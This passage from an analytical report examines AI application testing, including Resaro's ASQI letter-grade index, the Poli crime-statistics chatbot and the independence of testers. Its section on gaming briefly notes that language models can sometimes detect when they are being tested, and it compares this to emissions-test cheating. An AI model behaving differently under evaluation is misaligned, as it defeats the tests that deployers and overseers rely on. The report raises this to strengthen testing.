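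The low number for benchmarks fits the argument for tailored tests, but it is weak evidence that benchmarks would have done worse. The pilot's purpose was to test applications, and the participating testing companies earn their income from specialist tests. Nobody ran both kinds of test on every application and compared the results.

Finding or creating suitable test data was by far the most common difficulty, arising in 13 of the 17 cases. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, needed someone to annotate them again before software could use them for scoring. A deployer that wants a tailored test should therefore expect to spend its own experts' time on it, even if it hires an outside tester.

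Most testers also used language models as judges, which read and scored the application's output. The foundation counts 14 such testers in its text but 13 in its table. These judges can handle free text at a scale that people cannot, but they can make the same sort of mistakes as the applications they score. Most testers checked the judges' scores against human ones. In the FinMate test, a language model only extracted the facts, and simpler software decided whether they were right. This limits the harm from a bad judgement, but a fact the model failed to extract would still count against FinMate.

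It is unclear how many of the pilot's tests Resaro carried out. Resaro counts four case studies from the pilot in its later paper on application testing, but the foundation's 2025 report lists Resaro as the tester only for Tookitaki and MSD. The financial crime case is evidently FinMate, and the healthcare case is probably MSD's confidential application. The other two cases are in recruitment and enterprise search. The foundation lists an application of each kind, but with other firms as the testers.

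The search case may be the Singapore Airlines assistant covered in Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. Resaro tested that assistant with IMDA, but IMDA places the work in its Gen AI Sandbox, a different programme, so Resaro may be using "pilot" loosely for several IMDA projects. That would explain the search case, but none of the Resaro tests that IMDA and the foundation list matches the recruitment case.

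## Deciding when an application is good enough

After a tester measures an application, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to launch. Tailored tests can make that decision harder because their results are difficult to compare across products, as Partnership on AI and Resaro concede. They also point out that the small organisations that cannot afford such tests are the least able to cope with a failure, and that their failures can harm people outside the organisation.

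Resaro's answer is the AI Solutions Quality Index, or ASQI. Hallensleben (2025), Resaro's chief trust officer, introduced the idea in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* with an imaginary car dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and running costs by insisting that the car is great. A real car buyer can look up the stopping distance and the crash rating, which someone other than the dealer has measured. Hallensleben wrote that people buying AI products often have little more than marketing prose to go on. Companies that build their own AI have a related problem, because their engineers do not know when to stop testing and refining it.

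### How the index works

An ASQI is a list of quality indicators for one kind of application, such as customer service chatbots. Each indicator is a question in plain language with five possible answers, from A to E. One question might be how well a chatbot handles spelling mistakes. To answer it, software could send the chatbot a few hundred misspelled queries, count the correct replies and convert the percentage into a letter. People without technical training can read the result and can use the same scale beforehand to say what they need.

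Resaro has adjusted the method. Hallensleben described the bottom level as the one people would choose if they were not really worried about an indicator, which suits a buyer writing a specification. In the 2026 version, the bottom level means inadequate performance and the top level means the state of the art. Hallensleben wanted about two dozen indicators, while Partnership on AI and Resaro suggest around fifteen. Neither text cites research for its number, so the numbers are probably judgements about how much a decision-maker can take in.

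The 2026 version also requires the indicators to be independent, so that high accuracy cannot hide poor robustness (how well an application copes with unusual or damaged input). For the same reason, Resaro does not combine the letters into an overall grade. Pant, Shah and colleagues at Wadhwani AI also reject a single score in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (2026). They drew on public health projects in India, including a tool that screens for lung disease from speech and coughs. They want separate results for the technical components, the user's whole task and performance under difficult conditions such as background noise. Their work gives some outside support for keeping scores separate, although nobody has tested whether buyers make better decisions that way.

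Chin's case for the index is about who gets to set expectations. She told ragTech that operators and compliance staff want a product that "delivers results and doesn't break guardrails", but usually have no technical training. She added that stating an expectation does little good if people can only hope that a black box meets it. So Resaro also released ASQI Engineer, an open-source program that runs the tests.

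*Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index Engineer (ASQI Engineer)*, an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, describes how the program keeps each set of tests in a container, a self-contained software package that runs the same way on different computers. The program can connect the application to a simulated user and to a second system that evaluates the replies. A configurable score card turns the measurements into levels. The first release focuses on chatbots. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, and the entry records no use cases.

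Automation reduces only part of the cost, since staff time was the main expense in the FinMate test. A second bank could reuse the indicators and the software, but it would still need test cases and correct answers that fit its own data. The savings are likely largest for problems that are similar everywhere, such as known attacks on chatbots, and smallest for factual accuracy. Partnership on AI and Resaro give no figures for how much a small deployer would save.

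### A police chatbot before an election

Resaro's most prominent use of the index was for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The ministry had published an annual crime report as a PDF of several hundred pages. In 2026 it replaced the report with a website whose main feature is a chatbot called Poli, according to DPZ's *Die Polizei-Zeitschrift Baden-Württemberg* (2026), the ministry's police magazine. Poli uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer citizens' questions about the crime statistics, and went live a few weeks before a state election.

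Crime figures are easy to misuse in a campaign, even when each one is correct. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* (2026) reported that offences had fallen by 5.7% to about 522,000. Domestic violence had meanwhile risen to a ten-year high of around 17,400 cases. If a voter asked whether the state had become safer, a chatbot could mislead them by mentioning only one of these facts. A test that checks individual numbers would miss this. DPZ writes that Poli is there to help people find the statistics and put them in context, so the ministry had reason to test for such omissions.

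Resaro used twelve indicators, covering five areas:

- factual accuracy
- robustness, including repeated questions, odd spellings and questions outside the subject
- safety, including bias, stereotypes and toxic replies
- security, including attempts to manipulate the chatbot in one message or over a whole conversation
- efficiency

The ministry received the results in two forms. The twelve letters formed the core of a recommendation to the minister, who decided whether to launch. Ministry staff could also look at individual prompts to see where the chatbot reached its limits and judge whether those cases mattered. Using both forms makes sense because a minister cannot read hundreds of test conversations, and staff need more than a letter to see what went wrong.

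Partnership on AI and Resaro say the results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision and that the chatbot has since performed as expected. They do not say which letter grades it received, which ones the ministry required or how anyone has measured its performance since. Resaro led the writing of that account, so it was assessing its own test. DPZ's article quotes an official on the ambitious schedule and on the new problems the team had to solve in data protection, IT security and AI, but does not mention Resaro or any test results. The case is good evidence that a public agency can use the index to make a decision, but it does not show whether the decision would have been different without the index.

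### One set of results, two decisions

Suppose a company tests a chatbot that could serve as either a helpdesk for its employees or a public information service. The letters and minimum levels below are invented.

| Indicator | Measured level | Minimum for the helpdesk | Minimum for the public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct facts | B | C | B |
| Gives the same answer to a reworded question | C | D | C |
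| Declines questions outside its subject | C | D | C |
| Resists attempts to manipulate it | D | D | B |
| Answers quickly | A | C | C |

The chatbot is acceptable as a helpdesk because it meets every minimum in that column. It fails as a public service because strangers will try to manipulate it, and a D is two levels too low. The low minimum for the helpdesk makes sense only if the chatbot cannot reach confidential records.

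An average would hide the problem. If an A is worth five points and an E one, this chatbot averages 3.4. A rival with a D for correct facts, a B for resisting manipulation and the same other grades also averages 3.4, but it gets too many facts wrong for either job.

### Who sets the levels

Partnership on AI and Resaro leave the deployer to set the minimum levels. They suggest it consider its tolerance for risk, who the users are, how closely people supervise the application and how well people do the same job. Resaro compared the accuracy of a tool that picks out abnormal chest X-rays at polyclinics with that of a practising radiologist. It also examined the trade-off between false alarms and missed findings, because a tool can have good overall accuracy and still miss too many abnormalities.

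Whoever draws the line between a B and a C has a lot of influence, and at present that is often the tester. Partnership on AI and Resaro say that ETSI, a European standards organisation, is preparing the method for standardisation, which would involve other people. Resaro also says that about 45 practitioners worked on sets of indicators for real uses at a workshop in Singapore in May 2026. Neither process guarantees a say to the people affected by errors, such as patients. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes affected communities among the stakeholders that an assessment should cover, but Chin's list of stakeholders does not.

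Deployers can also write and run their own indexes with ASQI Engineer. That gives them control, but it weakens the comparison with car ratings. If two hospitals write their own scales, both can report a B for accuracy even though one hospital's assistant makes twice as many mistakes as the other's. It would be better for similar products to share a scale and for each deployer to choose its own minimum on it. Hallensleben says an index must cover a class of uses "with just the right breadth", which is difficult because a broader class allows more comparisons but fits each product less closely.

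Tying the top level to the state of the art also means that a product graded A last year may get a B this year because other products have improved, even if neither the product nor the job has changed. A deployer would do better to record the performance it needs, such as at least 95% correct answers, alongside the letter grade.

### Overlapping indicators and hard choices

Robustness and accuracy cannot be fully independent. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly but only 72% of misspelled ones. If the tester uses 72% as the robustness score, a chatbot must be accurate to score well on robustness. The tester could instead report the share of its accuracy that the chatbot keeps on misspelled questions, which is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. This separates the two qualities better, but it can give a high letter grade for robustness to a chatbot that is wrong most of the time. For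 example, a chatbot that answers 40% of ordinary questions and 38% of misspelled ones correctly keeps 95% of its accuracy.

Resaro's requirement makes more sense as a rule about reporting. If each indicator has its own letter grade, a reader can see that the second chatbot is robust but usually wrong. The grades may still change together, for example when the developer switches to a better model.

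Separate letters also mean that one product will rarely be the clear winner. If two products were equally likely to lead on each of twelve independent indicators, with no ties, one of them would lead on all twelve in about one comparison in 2,048. Real indicators overlap and products often tie, so clear winners will be more common. But the more independent Resaro's indicators are, the more often a buyer will have to choose between products with different strengths.

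Minimum levels remove products that fail on something essential. If several remain, the buyer has to decide which indicators matter most, preferably before seeing the results, so that nobody adjusts the priorities to suit a favourite. Pant and colleagues propose a one-page card for each product that ends with one of four recommendations: not ready, pilot only, constrained rollout or ready to scale. The middle two are useful for a product with one known weakness. The chatbot in the table could start with a small group of registered customers while its developer works on its resistance to manipulation.

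### Gaming and updates

Goodhart's law applies to this index as it does to benchmarks, and open-source tests make it easier for vendors to practise for them. Using many separate indicators offers some protection, because a trick that improves the result on one, such as refusing every question, will often worsen the result on another. Testers can also publish their method but keep the questions private and replace them regularly.

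The comparison with cars is less reassuring here than Hallensleben suggests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Language models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, so testers should make their queries look like those of ordinary users and compare the results with the application's behaviour after launch.

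A test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. McGuigan and Cooper, in *Why AI assurance must go deeper than software testing*, argue for continuous assurance, partly because AI "continuously learns and drifts". Many chatbots do not learn from each conversation, but a new prompt or new documents can change their answers. Poli will need a new answer key each time the ministry adds another year's statistics. It may also become easier to manipulate without any change to the software, because attackers find new methods.

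Automated tests make it easy to check again after an update, but a letter grade can change even when the product has not. Suppose a B requires 90% correct answers and a chatbot's true accuracy is 92%. In a test of 100 questions, it has about an 18% chance of scoring below 90% and dropping to a C. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1%. A report should therefore give the number of questions and the margin of error next to each grade. It should also identify the exact version tested, including major components from other suppliers, as Pant and colleagues recommend.

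### Paying for an independent test

Kim and colleagues favour third-party testing because a company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. McGuigan and Cooper also want to stop technology companies from "marking their own homework". But an outside tester has interests too. The deployer usually chooses and pays the tester, often wants to launch, and may not rehire a firm that gives low marks. Resaro has a further stake because it designed the index, runs tests with it and sells the platform used to run them.

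Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes ways to make testers more trustworthy. Policymakers would support a skills framework and professional standards. Professional bodies would publish a register of their members, assess them regularly, investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and expel members who break the rules. Testers would also carry indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable cover.

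Most of these measures target incompetence and misconduct. They would have less effect on a tester that follows the rules but gives a paying client the benefit of the doubt. Two other proposals address that problem more directly. Partnership on AI wants funders to support non-profit testers, who would depend less on the companies they assess. It also suggests that professional bodies consider giving overseers access to client information. An overseer could then check a confidential test, such as the one in Baden-Württemberg, even if the public never saw the results.

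Rerunning a test is another safeguard. If a tester shares its questions and score card, the deployer or a second firm can repeat the measurements with ASQI Engineer. This would expose a calculation error or selective reporting. It would not reveal that the questions were too easy, so the second firm should also write some of its own.

### What technical tests leave out

Even if an application deserved an A on every indicator, two large areas would remain unexamined, according to Resaro's *What Can You Actually Assure in AI?*. The company divides AI assurance into three layers. The first is the deploying organisation, including its policies, risk management and staff skills. The second is the AI product itself, including its model, data, documentation and infrastructure. The third is what happens to people once the product is in use, including whether anyone tracks incidents and whether those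 affected can complain and get a remedy.

ASQI belongs mainly to the second layer. In Resaro's example of a diagnostic tool, tests can measure how well the tool performs, but someone also has to ask how the hospital vetted the vendor and whether its doctors know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A doctor who accepts every suggestion will pass on all the tool's mistakes. Kim and colleagues assess this context by interviewing the people involved and comparing the organisation's practices with a written rubric. They have tried this on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They describe the evidence as early and do not claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes.

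Resaro says no layer can substitute for another, although it calls good governance nearly futile if the product is unsound. For Poli, the first layer would include who at the ministry corrects a wrong answer and how quickly. The third would include whether citizens get an accurate picture of crime in their state, which the ministry could check by asking some of them.
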